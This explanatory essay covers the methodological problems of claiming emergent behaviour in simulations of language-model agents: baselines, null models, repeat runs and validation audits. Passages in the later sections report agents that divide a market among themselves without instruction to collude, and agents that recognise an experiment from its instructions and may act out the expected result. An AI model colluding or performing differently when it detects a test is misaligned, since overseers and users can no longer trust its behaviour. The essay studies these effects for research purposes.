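# Why there are no shared benchmarks or baselines for emergent behaviour in simulations of language-model agents

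## What is said to emerge when language-model agents interact?

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. A *language-model agent* is a language model with a role, a memory and a set of actions, which a surrounding program calls repeatedly to decide what the agent does next. Since about 2023, researchers have been putting many such agents into one simulated setting and recording what happens to the group. The settings vary. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes OASIS, which imitates Twitter and Reddit with up to a million agents, and Project Sid, which puts up to a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft.

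Project Sid reported that its agents took up trades such as farming and guarding, followed shared tax rules and passed religious ideas from one settlement to the next. OASIS reported that misinformation spread and opinion polarised. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, mention reports of governance structures, token economies and a new religion on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all agents. Such patterns are usually said to have "emerged", meaning that nobody wrote them into any one agent and that they arose from the agents' interactions. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a pattern arose from interaction, and no agreed comparison case.

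### Inside Smallville

Most later work builds on Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). It ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model now several generations old, but researchers still use its design. One turn of the agents' loop goes roughly like this.

1. The researchers write a paragraph about each agent. John Lin keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program cuts the paragraph into phrases and stores them as John's first memories.
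2. At each time step the program tells the agent what lies within its visual range and adds these observations to the agent's "memory stream", a dated list of plain sentences.
3. The stream soon outgrows the *prompt*, the text that the program hands to the model, so the program has to pick. It scores every memory for recency (a value that decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour since the last retrieval), importance (a mark from 1 to 10 that the language model itself supplies) and relevance (closeness in meaning to the present situation). It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three with equal weight, and puts the top memories into the prompt.
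4. Two or three times a game day, when enough important things have happened, the program asks the model for general conclusions from the latest hundred memories. It also asks for a plan of the day, first in five to eight broad chunks and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Conclusions and plans go into the memory stream as well.
5. Given the persona, the time, the new observation and the retrieved memories, the model writes whether the agent carries on with its plan or reacts. The program turns the answer into movement on a map.
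6. If the reaction is to talk, the model writes an opening line from the first agent's memories. The second agent receives that line as an event, the model writes a reply from the second agent's memories, and so on until one of them ends the conversation. Then the next time step begins.

Park and colleagues note that talk of agents "going" somewhere or "taking" an action is shorthand, and the same is true of "remembering" and "deciding" here. A single language model writes both sides of every conversation in the town.

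The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam Moore, the intention to run for mayor. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about the candidacy. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other had risen from 0.167 to 0.74. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. When the researchers asked the absentees, three said they had other commitments, and the other four expressed interest but had made no plan to come.

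The evidence that news of the party spread through conversation is stronger than the evidence about why agents attended. Only Isabella knew of the party at the start, so without conversation the count would have stayed at one. For each agent that answered "yes", Park and colleagues found the conversation in its memory stream. An agent also had to hear of the party before it could come, but it is hard to say whether anything else in two days of village life affected its attendance, because the model may tend to accept invitations. Park and colleagues suspected something similar. They thought that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully, had made the agents "overly cooperative". Isabella rarely said no to anyone's ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event that had little to do with her character. They asked for "rigorous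 benchmarks" in future work.

### What changed from hand-written rules

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In an *agent-based model*, a computer works out how a population behaves from the behaviour of its individual members. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists the basic parts as agents, an environment and interactions. Traditionally, the modeller writes the rules that the agents follow. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an agent buys some of a resource if the price is at a certain level and the agent's need has reached a threshold. Anyone can read that rule, change it and run the model again.

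Nobody wrote a rule for accepting party invitations in Smallville. The agents' responses come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers fixed by training, which reflect what the training text said about parties. This lets agents gossip, haggle and misunderstand each other in ordinary language, which no modeller could script line by line. But it also gives every group pattern a second possible origin, because language-model agents, unlike older ones, have a great deal of background knowledge of the world. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that when these agents converge on a norm, they may have worked it out between them or retrieved it from training. The researchers apply the same caution to Project Sid, since human writing is full of farmers, guards, taxes and religions.

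A *model prior* is the answer a model tends to give before it receives input from any other agent. Much of the dispute over emergence in these simulations is about how far a group's answers ever move from that prior.

### The micro level, the macro level and weak emergence

The micro level consists of the individual agents, including what each has in memory and what each does. The macro level consists of properties of the group, such as how many agents know about the party or how opinion on the mayor is split. *Emergent behaviour* is a macro-level pattern that is produced by interaction among the agents and that nobody wrote into any one of them.

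Philosophers have long argued over how strong a notion emergence should be. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) provides the version that suits computer simulations. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Weak emergence involves no new force, whereas in strong emergence the whole acts on its parts in a way that the parts cannot account for. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

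Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells with one rule. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule can produce the "glider", a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and produces gliders as it goes. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to let it run, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

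For language-model agents, the rule that governs the parts is the model together with the program around it. The outside influences include the personas and every random choice of a word. By this standard emergence is not much of an achievement. "Emergence is cheap", write Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, who readily grant that populations of language-model agents have it. They doubt something narrower, which is whether words like "cooperation" fit. Cooperation is a problem only for agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group, and a text predictor, they argue, has nothing at stake. (Their own experiment could not test this properly, because in the environment as they had programmed it one agent's choices never affected another's outcome.)

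Bedau's definition excludes unanimity among agents that would all give the same answer to a question the first time anyone asked. Such unanimity is a macro-level pattern, but interaction did not produce it, so one can work out the group's verdict by asking the agents separately and adding up the replies, without running the simulation.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) also points out that seeing a pattern appear in a language-model simulation does not tell a researcher which candidate rule produced it. Zhao and colleagues explain that growing a phenomenon in a simulation shows one sufficient way to produce it, but there may be others.

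### Runs, baselines and benchmarks

In an experiment by Downes and colleagues, the refill rule of a shared stock produced a pattern that could be mistaken for a social convention. Groups of four agents drew on the stock over eight periods, and all 45 groups that ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with exactly 30 units in it. The rule added a tenth of the gap between the current level and 300, so a group that emptied the stock always found 30 units there next time, and four agents taking about 15 each emptied it every time. Simple scripts that withdraw at any rate above a certain threshold also reach 30, within two to four periods.

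Five terms for this kind of checking recur from here on.

- A *run* is one complete execution of a simulation, such as the two days in Smallville. It is usually the proper unit for statistics, because agents that talk to each other are not independent observations, and 25 villagers in one run do not amount to 25 data points.
- A *baseline* is the comparison case against which one judges a result. Park and colleagues had crowdworkers answer interview questions in the agents' place, and 100 evaluators ranked the answers of both for believability. That baseline concerned single agents. For the party and the network of acquaintances they compared only the start of the run with its end.
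- A *null model* is a baseline that keeps everything except the mechanism under test. The scripts in the stock experiment are one: same stock, same refill rule, no language model.
- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, measurements and scoring rules that lets different systems or studies be compared. WebArena, for instance, sets single agents tasks on working websites such as shops and forums.
- *Validation* is the work of showing that a simulation is good enough evidence for the claim that someone draws from it, for example by checking whether a simulated rumour reaches as many people as a real one did.

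### Simulating people and studying AI populations

How good is good enough depends on what the simulation is for, and there are two quite different purposes in play.

One purpose is to learn about human societies, with agents standing in for people. Researchers have used AgentSociety, a simulated city of more than 10,000 agents, for experiments on universal basic income, hurricanes and the spread of inflammatory messages, most of which nobody could run on a real population. Claims of this kind are about humans, so they need evidence that the agents respond to a changed incentive or a new rule as people would. Li and Tao's main complaint is that researchers tend instead to check whether the transcripts sound like people, which is easier. An agent can stay in character throughout while making decisions by a process quite unlike a person's.

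The other purpose is to learn how populations of AI agents behave, including whether they are safe. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that such populations deserve study in their own right. They cite experiments in which agents divided a simulated market among themselves without being told to collude, and others in which a population developed a collective bias that its members did not have individually. If these results hold up, making each agent behave well alone does not ensure that the population will behave well. Lee and colleagues would call a population an AI society only if its agents had their own objectives, shared rules and autonomy, and if there were enough of them in sustained contact. They think no existing system meets all these criteria. Smallville does not, because its agents share cooperative goals and 25 agents are too few.

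For this second purpose, researchers need to know whether the pattern would recur among agents that companies actually deploy and what would have to change to prevent it, whether or not the agents resemble humans. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five parallel worlds for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a single company's model, and the fifth mixed them. The outcomes ranged from stable, deliberative government to the collapse of the whole population, and agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed world than in the single-model world. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety testing should cover the whole system of agents and environment. That may well be right, but they ran each condition only once, with live news and weather flowing into every world. Small accidents early in a run can change how such a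 simulation develops, so without repeat runs nobody can say how much of the difference between two worlds is due to the models and how much to chance.

Some projects don't commit to either purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles*, a 2025 paper that sorts simulations by their goals, has a category for open-ended societies that researchers run to observe "whatever emerges", and includes Smallville among the examples. When researchers don't name a target in advance, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the result.

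### Twelve agents agree

An invented case shows a problem that both purposes share. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, must decide whether their village should close its main street to cars. They talk for five rounds and then vote unanimously to close it. The transcript contains arguments, concessions and several lines in which an agent credits a neighbour with changing its mind.

The agents may have voted to close streets to cars because a few started out in favour and persuaded the others. Or the model may lean towards closing streets, in which case every agent would have voted yes in private before the first round and the discussion made no difference. Neither the transcript nor the vote can show which happened. The vote would be the same in both cases, and a model that has learned from human debates can produce the concessions either way, since that is how people write when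 they come to agree.

A sociologist who takes the result for persuasion may publish a fact about one model's training as a finding about deliberation. A safety tester whose twelve trading agents have all settled on a higher price needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If each agent would have picked that price alone, the model needs fixing, and tests on single agents would have caught the problem. If the agents talked each other into it, those tests would have missed it, and restricting who can message whom might help. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the twelve would have chosen without communicating, and that figure is missing.

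## What would the group have done without interaction, and why is that hard to say?

A private poll of the twelve agents about the main street, taken at the start, would give a count to compare with the vote, but the cause of any gap between the two would be unclear. Over five rounds of talk, each agent receives other agents' arguments, but it also writes a good deal of text itself, gets many more model calls and votes from a much longer prompt. The poll removes all of these at once, so any of them could account for the gap.

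Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters. They built groups of eight agents from one model, identical except for a private brief that came in two versions. For 30 rounds the agents talked in pairs, with others who held the same brief, about how to divide a $10 million community grant. Before and after, each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with grants, and the researchers added up how far its scores had moved on five traits. They took the same measurement on agents that never talked to anyone, in three versions:

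- Compared with agents that had no brief and no conversation, the talkers moved 0.49 points further.
- Compared with agents that had the same briefs and no conversation, they moved 0.92 points further.
- Compared with agents that had the same briefs and spent the 30 rounds reasoning alone, with the same number of model calls, they moved 0.23 points further.

So about three quarters of the 0.92 also appeared in agents that had only their own output to respond to. The remaining 0.23 could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from -0.03 to 0.48. A second scenario, about retraining workers, gave similar results. The agents that talked to a partner moved furthest in both scenarios, as Zheng and colleagues stress, but the experiment is much better evidence that 30 rounds of activity change an agent than that talking to a partner does.

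A group like this is a complex adaptive system, meaning many parts that keep adjusting to one another. If a researcher removes an agent's neighbours, the agent spends its day differently and has different memories to act on the next morning. The researcher has to decide what the agent does instead. Stopping the agents from talking may not isolate them either, because they can still affect one another through a shared stock of resources, a market price or the ranking of posts in a feed. Li and Tao argue that in real societies such channels often matter more than what people say to each other.

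### Twenty-four agents and ten names

Suppose 24 agents, all running the same model, each have to choose one of ten names for a new square. After they talk in pairs for a while, 22 of them want Linden Square. The researcher compares all 276 possible pairs of agents and finds that 84% agree.

This effect is enormous compared with uniform chance. If every agent picked each of the ten names with probability 0.1, two agents would both pick Linden with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The same is true of the other nine names, so a random pair would match 10% of the time.

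Now suppose the model has a favourite. Asked in private, every agent says Linden with probability 0.9 and each of the other nine names with probability 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The chance that a pair matches is then

0.9² + 9 × (0.1/9)² = 0.81 + 0.001 ≈ 0.81

About 81% of pairs match before anyone has talked, so the observed 84% is close to what we would expect without interaction. Groups also vary by chance. In 29% of such groups, at least 23 of the 24 agents would say Linden in private, and in 8% all 24 would. If the model answered Linden with probability 0.99, all 24 would say it in private in 79% of groups.

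The share of matching pairs also doesn't show which name won. If all 24 agents had settled on a name that the model rarely gives in private, every pair would match, just as when all of them choose Linden, but private preference could not plausibly explain the agreement. Researchers who look for conventions in naming games therefore need the model's prior for every name on the list.

### What each baseline can rule out

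Uniform chance and private answers are two of seven candidates. They answer different questions, and a result can beat one and lose to another.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | Calculates the result with every option equally likely | The agents have no preferences and no influence on each other |
| The same agents alone | Puts the same question to each agent without messages from others | The group result is the sum of private answers |
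| Random agents | Runs the same environment with agents that act at random | The environment yields the pattern whatever the agents do |
| Reshuffled records | Shuffles recorded actions between agents or moments | The pattern depends only on how often each action occurred |
| One agent, whole task | Gives a single agent the group's budget | The gain comes from extra computation |
| Hand-written rules | Replaces the language model with a short script | The simple rule is enough |
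| A human group | Gives people the same task | The agents match these people on this measure |

Random agents differ from uniform chance because they act inside the environment, where the effects of their actions add up. Agents that wander at random through a village with one café will often meet there. A researcher who had only calculated the odds of meeting on an empty map might report the café as a social hub.

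The single-agent baseline has been tested most thoroughly, in work on teams of agents that solve problems with known answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies. Many researchers compare a team with one "greedy" answer, which a model produces by choosing the most likely word at every step. The audit found 123 comparisons in which the team beat the greedy answer and the study also reported a second baseline, where one model answers several times and the final answer is chosen by a vote or a similar method. In 53 of the 123, the team did no better than this second baseline.

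An experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, comes close to the comparison missing from the village vote. Five agents debated questions, and the researchers also took a majority vote over the agents' initial answers. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote before the debate 74.7%. Comparing only the first two figures would suggest that debate raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, but on average it lowered accuracy by about 3 points compared with the vote on the initial answers.

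This comparison is lenient to the vote in one respect and harsh in another, since the debate used far more computation and still lost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns that into a rule. If a baseline without communication does at least as well on no more resources, communication has added nothing beyond what those resources could buy. To credit communication with a gain, one needs a baseline that used at least as much as the team. The sums are easy to get wrong. A debate with K agents and T rounds, in which every agent reads the others' latest messages, uses as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as

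KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes and does not just read. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5 that makes 20 answers, although the debate took only ten model calls.

The results at equal budgets conflict. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the amount of written reasoning constant and found that one agent matched or beat the team on questions that require several linked facts. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that teams were more accurate and more efficient on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points lower on the same test than a vote with an equal budget. The studies used different models and counted budgets differently, so neither result refutes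 the other. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent played all the team's roles in turn within a single conversation and matched teams built from copies of one model.

This baseline does not carry over directly because a simulated village has no right answers to score. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is to give one model the list of villagers and ask it to predict their choices. If the prediction matches the simulation, the 24 separate agents and their conversations may have been unnecessary.

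Comparing a simulation with one that uses hand-written rules tests whether the language model is necessary. *POSIM* (2026), a simulator of public opinion on social media, has a version without a language model, in which each agent draws its type of behaviour from probabilities based on past records. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, want such a comparison before anyone uses a simulation to explain a social mechanism. They say the language model should explain something that a minimal script does not.

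Even a script needs repeat runs, because chance makes its runs differ. *SocioVerse2* (2026) scores ten runs of a rule-based model against a reference result to show how much agreement to expect when runs differ only by chance. It then scores language-model agents against the same reference. In Minority Games, where players win by choosing the less popular option, agents on two of the three language models scored above the rule-based runs. They did so because their runs lay closer to the average of the ten rule-based runs than individual rule-based runs did, so agents that vary too little could also earn a high score.

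A human group is the natural comparison when agents stand in for people, but comparing the two doesn't show whether interaction produced the pattern in either. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran, with LLM agents, a large experiment in which people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Players earn most by defecting against someone who cooperates, and both do well if both cooperate. Of the nine models tested, Llama 4 came closest to the human curve, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. The researchers then used Llama 4 for the rest of the study, so part of the agreement comes from having selected the closest model.

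### Equifinality, accidents and shared weights

Different definitions of emergence require different rows of the table. If a researcher means only that nobody programmed the pattern, reading the code is enough, without a baseline. On Bedau's definition, the researcher has to show that adding up the agents' private answers does not give the result. Others mean that the group carries information that no member does, and testing this requires reshuffled records. Three people using these definitions could watch the same 24 agents and disagree about whether Linden Square emerged, and more data would not resolve the disagreement.

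Researchers also have a lot of freedom in what to measure. In the naming experiment, they could measure the share of matching pairs, the number of surviving names, the time to agreement or the size of the largest bloc. If someone tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Besides personality, Zheng and colleagues measured conformity and consistency. Both measures missed the researchers' own criteria in the grant scenario and met them in the other scenario. The researchers acknowledge that they named the questionnaire as their main outcome in the manuscript, without registering it externally beforehand. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers register the measure and the expected direction before they test a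 rule, then run the same simulated world with and without it. Of 23 rules, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

A predicted effect can still arise through a different mechanism from the one proposed. In one of those simulated worlds, cooperation was supposed to spread by contagion, but some of the effects were already there in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. This is *equifinality*, in which different mechanisms lead to the same group-level pattern. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found it in simulations whose curves matched those of human players. On a regular grid, how often individuals cooperated varied more among people (a standard deviation of 0.17) than among agents (0.07). The agents also followed different rules from people when responding to their neighbours' last moves. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with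 ones that decided by coin flip, the correlation with the human curve on a more irregular network rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They tried this because some people in the original experiment may have played at random. Even so, it is hard to learn much about how players decide from the better fit.

Early accidents cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose the model has no favourite name, but agents copy whoever they talked to last. One name gets slightly ahead in the first round, more agents copy it, and the run ends in unanimity. Run the simulation again and another name wins. A single run cannot distinguish this from a strong prior for the winning name, whereas a series of runs can, because a prior would give the same winner nearly every time. (Averaging over the runs would hide it again, since each name wins about a tenth of them, as in uniform chance.)

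The number of runs needed depends on the comparison, but three are very few. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment with three runs of 200 rounds in each condition, and compares every run with the other two, which gives some idea of how repeatable a result is. Three runs per condition are too few for a test between two conditions, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, a two-sided test based on these divisions cannot give a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect) below 2/20, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues faced this limit when they tried their experiment without the memory module. With four runs in each condition, the limit falls to 2/70, about 0.03.

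Counting agents instead of runs can overstate the evidence, because agents in the same run may give correlated answers. In the worker-retraining scenario, Zheng and colleagues compared agents that talked with agents that had neither a brief nor a conversation. An analysis of individual agents gave a p-value of 0.002, and an analysis of whole runs gave 0.054. By a standard formula, n agents whose answers correlate at ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 24 agents in the naming experiment would carry about as much information as two independent agents.

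Shared weights make agents alike even when they have never interacted. The private answers of 24 copies of one model are like 24 throws of one loaded die. The throws are independent, but adding more only tells us about that die. A finding about language-model agents in general therefore needs several models as well as several runs. Zheng and colleagues tried five more models, with three runs per condition, and the average effect of conversation over the two scenarios was positive in all five.

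### Birds on islands

Ecologists had a very similar argument that lasted more than 25 years. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued that competition between bird species had shaped which of them lived together on the islands of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. One of his "assembly rules" was that some pairs of species never coexist, which produces a checkerboard pattern on a chart of species against islands. Nobody could remove competition from the real islands, so in 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff used a computer to assign species to islands at random, keeping the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species the same as in reality. Many of the patterns Diamond had attributed to competition still appeared.

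*Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) describes an older case in which the null model reversed the conclusion. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and ecologists took this as evidence that close relatives compete. But any small sample has fewer species per genus than a large one, as Maillefer showed in 1929 by drawing species from a shuffled deck of cards. Compared with random samples of the same size, islands have slightly more species per genus.

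In 1984 Robert Colwell and David Winkler gave defenders of competition a good reply to Connor and Simberloff. They pointed out that a null model built from observed data may already contain the effect it is supposed to leave out, which they called the Narcissus effect. For example, two species might live on two separate islands because each drives the other out. A null model that keeps the totals must put each species on one island and one species on each island. The species live apart in both of the possible arrangements, so the null model always predicts separation and competition looks unnecessary. If each species instead landed on one of the islands at random, regardless of the other, they would share an island half the time.

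The same thing can happen to the 24 agents. Once all of them have chosen Linden, reshuffling the choices among them changes nothing, so the test can never show that their agreement is surprising, however it came about. Reshuffling tests of interaction have to disturb something else, such as timing. An agent that answers "alone" after the run is no better as a baseline, because it still remembers the conversations.

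A test can also make the opposite error and find structure in entirely random data, which Gotelli, following an earlier author, calls the Jack Horner effect. Testing for interaction against uniform chance in the naming experiment leads to a comparable mistake, because any strong favourite will produce a positive result even without interaction. Gotelli reports that many ecological data sets also look patterned against a uniform null model but random against one that keeps the observed frequencies. Colwell and Winkler, quoted in McClain et al. (2007), write that one compares the data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", so whoever runs the test has to defend that model.

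A similar problem arises in network science. The simplest null model for a network keeps the number of people and links but places the links at random, which gives everyone roughly the same number. In a network of 1,000 people with ten links each, two people share about 0.1 acquaintances by chance (10 × 10 / 1,000). Real networks often have hubs, and two hubs with 200 links each would share about 40 by chance (200 × 200 / 1,000). That is far more than the first null model predicts, but about what a model that keeps each person's number of links would predict. Connor and Simberloff's fixed totals make the same correction, if species are treated as linked to islands.

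Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a version of this in their cooperation game. They rewired the network every round but kept each player's number of neighbours the same, so that nobody had lasting partners. People had cooperated less under rewiring on both networks, but the agents cooperated less only on the grid. On the irregular network, their cooperation rose from 31% to 36%. This comparison requires a null model that keeps the number of neighbours fixed, but researchers must still decide what else to hold fixed, such as clusters of mutual friends. The Narcissus effect returns as the null model copies more features from the observed network, because there is less left to find.

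Ecologists did settle part of their dispute. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species co-occurrence*, collected 96 published charts of species and sites and generated 1,000 random versions of each with the totals fixed. For each pair of species, they multiplied the number of sites that had only the first by the number that had only the second, then averaged the products over all pairs. The real charts scored on average 2.63 standard deviations above their random versions, which means that species live together less often than expected by chance. The reason remained open, because two species may need different habitats, or may have evolved in different places and never met. Gotelli and McCabe say that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from charts of presence and absence.

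Ecologists did not agree on one correct null model either. Gotelli denies that there is one, and *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) still found a Narcissus effect weakening studies of how species composition varies between places. But ecologists did develop a way to check null models before trusting them. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend trying them on artificial data with known amounts of pattern and randomness. Researchers who simulate agents could do this more easily than ecologists. They can build one population whose members never receive a message and another whose members always copy their neighbours, give both the same model prior, and see whether a proposed test of emergence distinguishes the two.

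## How do researchers now decide that something emerged?

Few researchers who simulate groups of language-model agents choose a null model. More often they judge whether the group behaved as people do. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers had checked their simulations in 35 papers, all of which used several interacting agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. They searched for papers in March 2025, so the review covers roughly the first two years after Smallville.

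The main checks fell into five kinds, and some papers had more than one.

- In 14 papers, the researchers argued that the outcome resembled a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber or a herd.
- In 12, people or another language model rated whether the agents' behaviour was believable.
- In 12, the researchers compared the output with human data, such as real posts, purchases or the results of an experiment.
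- In two, they compared the simulation with an earlier simulation.
- In one, they varied the settings to see whether the outcome held or shifted as expected.

Larooij and Törnberg treat the first two kinds as mostly subjective. Fifteen of the 35 papers offered only subjective checks, and 22 relied mainly on them. About half included some objective comparison with the outside world, which the reviewers see as progress over older agent-based models. One person did all the coding, so a second coder might have reached slightly different counts.

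The list does not include a comparison with the same agents running without interacting. The reviewers drew their categories from the papers, so such comparisons were presumably rare. A study can therefore pass every check on the list, as the vote on the main street might, without showing whether interaction produced the pattern.

### Believable to a reader, or to another model

Believability is a fairly easy test to pass. In an earlier project, Park and colleagues built a synthetic Reddit and asked people to pick out the simulated conversations. Several later studies ran similar tests. But untrained readers are poor at telling machine text from human text, and they miss differences that show up in statistical comparisons. Agents tend to write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do.

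Many researchers now use a language model as the rater, probably because it is cheap. Yu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge whether answers came from a person or a machine, although earlier work suggested that models are unreliable at this. Larooij and Törnberg object that the procedure is circular and that models tend to favour their own output. A model trained on the same text as the agents it rates is likely to share their assumptions about how people behave, for example in a village meeting.

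Even a careful comparison can measure the wrong thing. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a feed-ranking algorithm affects political arguments, evidence that the simulated posts read like real ones is barely relevant. Evidence that agents share what they see about as often as people do would be more useful. Comparing the outcome with a well-known pattern is an even weaker test, because a researcher can usually find some pattern that resembles the outcome, and the model may have been trained on descriptions of it.

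### Averages and spread

Studies that do use human data mostly compare averages. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulations from 2023 to 2025, chosen because they were highly cited or appeared at leading conferences. Fourteen had some outside reference for human behaviour, and all 14 compared averages. The agents' average clearly agreed with the reference in seven. Only nine looked at variance, meaning how much the agents differed from one another, and in seven of those the agents varied less than people.

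In one game, for example, each player guesses a number, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Like people, GPT-4 agents favoured 33, 50 and 66, but they chose the numbers in between much less often than people do.

The missing spread can change what a group does, as in Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model. Suppose 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead has a threshold of about 50, the average of the first crowd, nobody starts. A simulation could therefore match the human average exactly and still be wrong about whether a riot happens.

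Wu and colleagues attribute the narrow spread in agents' behaviour to training, which rewards a model for common answers, so that agents behave like an "average persona". Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend on this spread, such as questions about tipping points. Four of those nine checked both the average and the variance.

The review's findings on caution are more encouraging. Eighteen studies limited their claims to qualitative patterns at the group level, and 20 did at least some sensitivity analysis, although nine of those analyses were only partial. These studies were more cautious than those in the larger review, perhaps because they were more prominent.

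Wu and colleagues compare three prominent studies of cooperation whose results appear to conflict. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were very forgiving in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Akata and colleagues found models that never cooperated again after a betrayal, and Piatti and colleagues found that most models could not keep a shared resource from running out. The studies used different games, models and prompts, so it is hard to say whether their results contradict each other.

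### The PIMMUR audit

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* is the largest audit so far, covering 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles that the researchers drew from a pilot review of 39 papers and then applied to work published between December 2022 and May 2026. They registered the plan beforehand. Three language models screened the papers by majority vote, which matched the human decision on 97 of 100 sampled records.

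| Principle | What counted as meeting it | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have at least one assigned trait, such as an age, a personality or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | One agent's output reaches another, directly or through the environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents act repeatedly and keep something from earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six models find content in the prompts that could steer agents towards the result | 46.7% |
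| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six models can identify the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with human data | 36.1% |

The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge. The auditors suspect that missing information often hides a failure, so they treat the figures as upper limits.

Overall, 91.1% of studies failed at least one principle and 14 studies met all six. The rest had no recorded failure but left something unreported. The 91.1% sounds worse than it is, because testing studies against six principles produces a high overall failure rate even when most studies meet each one. If 80% of studies met each principle, independently of the others, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, would meet all six. The rates for each principle are more informative. Most researchers give their agents traits, contact and memory, but far fewer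 write neutral prompts, disguise the experiment or look at human data.

To measure unawareness, the auditors gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall, with individual scores ranging from 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They recognised about 95% of bargaining games but only 8% of simulations of crowd movement. An agent that recognises an experiment may act out the expected result, as human volunteers do. In 1959, the psychologist Martin Orne reported that an effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

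But a model that can identify an experiment when asked may not be thinking about it while playing a villager. The models that took this test were also newer than those in many of the original simulations, and a 2023 model may have missed what a 2026 model spots. The auditors argue that the problem grows with capability, because older models recognised only 50.8% of experiments in the pilot review. They may be right, but the pilot used a different and much smaller set of studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

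The figure for steering is less reliable. On average the six models flagged 50.6% of prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 26.9%. The auditors compared the models with human verdicts on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models averaged 0.49. They were especially prone to flag personality traits, which the human judges considered a normal way to make agents differ. The abstract describes the flagged prompts as having "pre-determined the outcome", but the models had only judged whether the prompts contained anything that *could* steer the agents.

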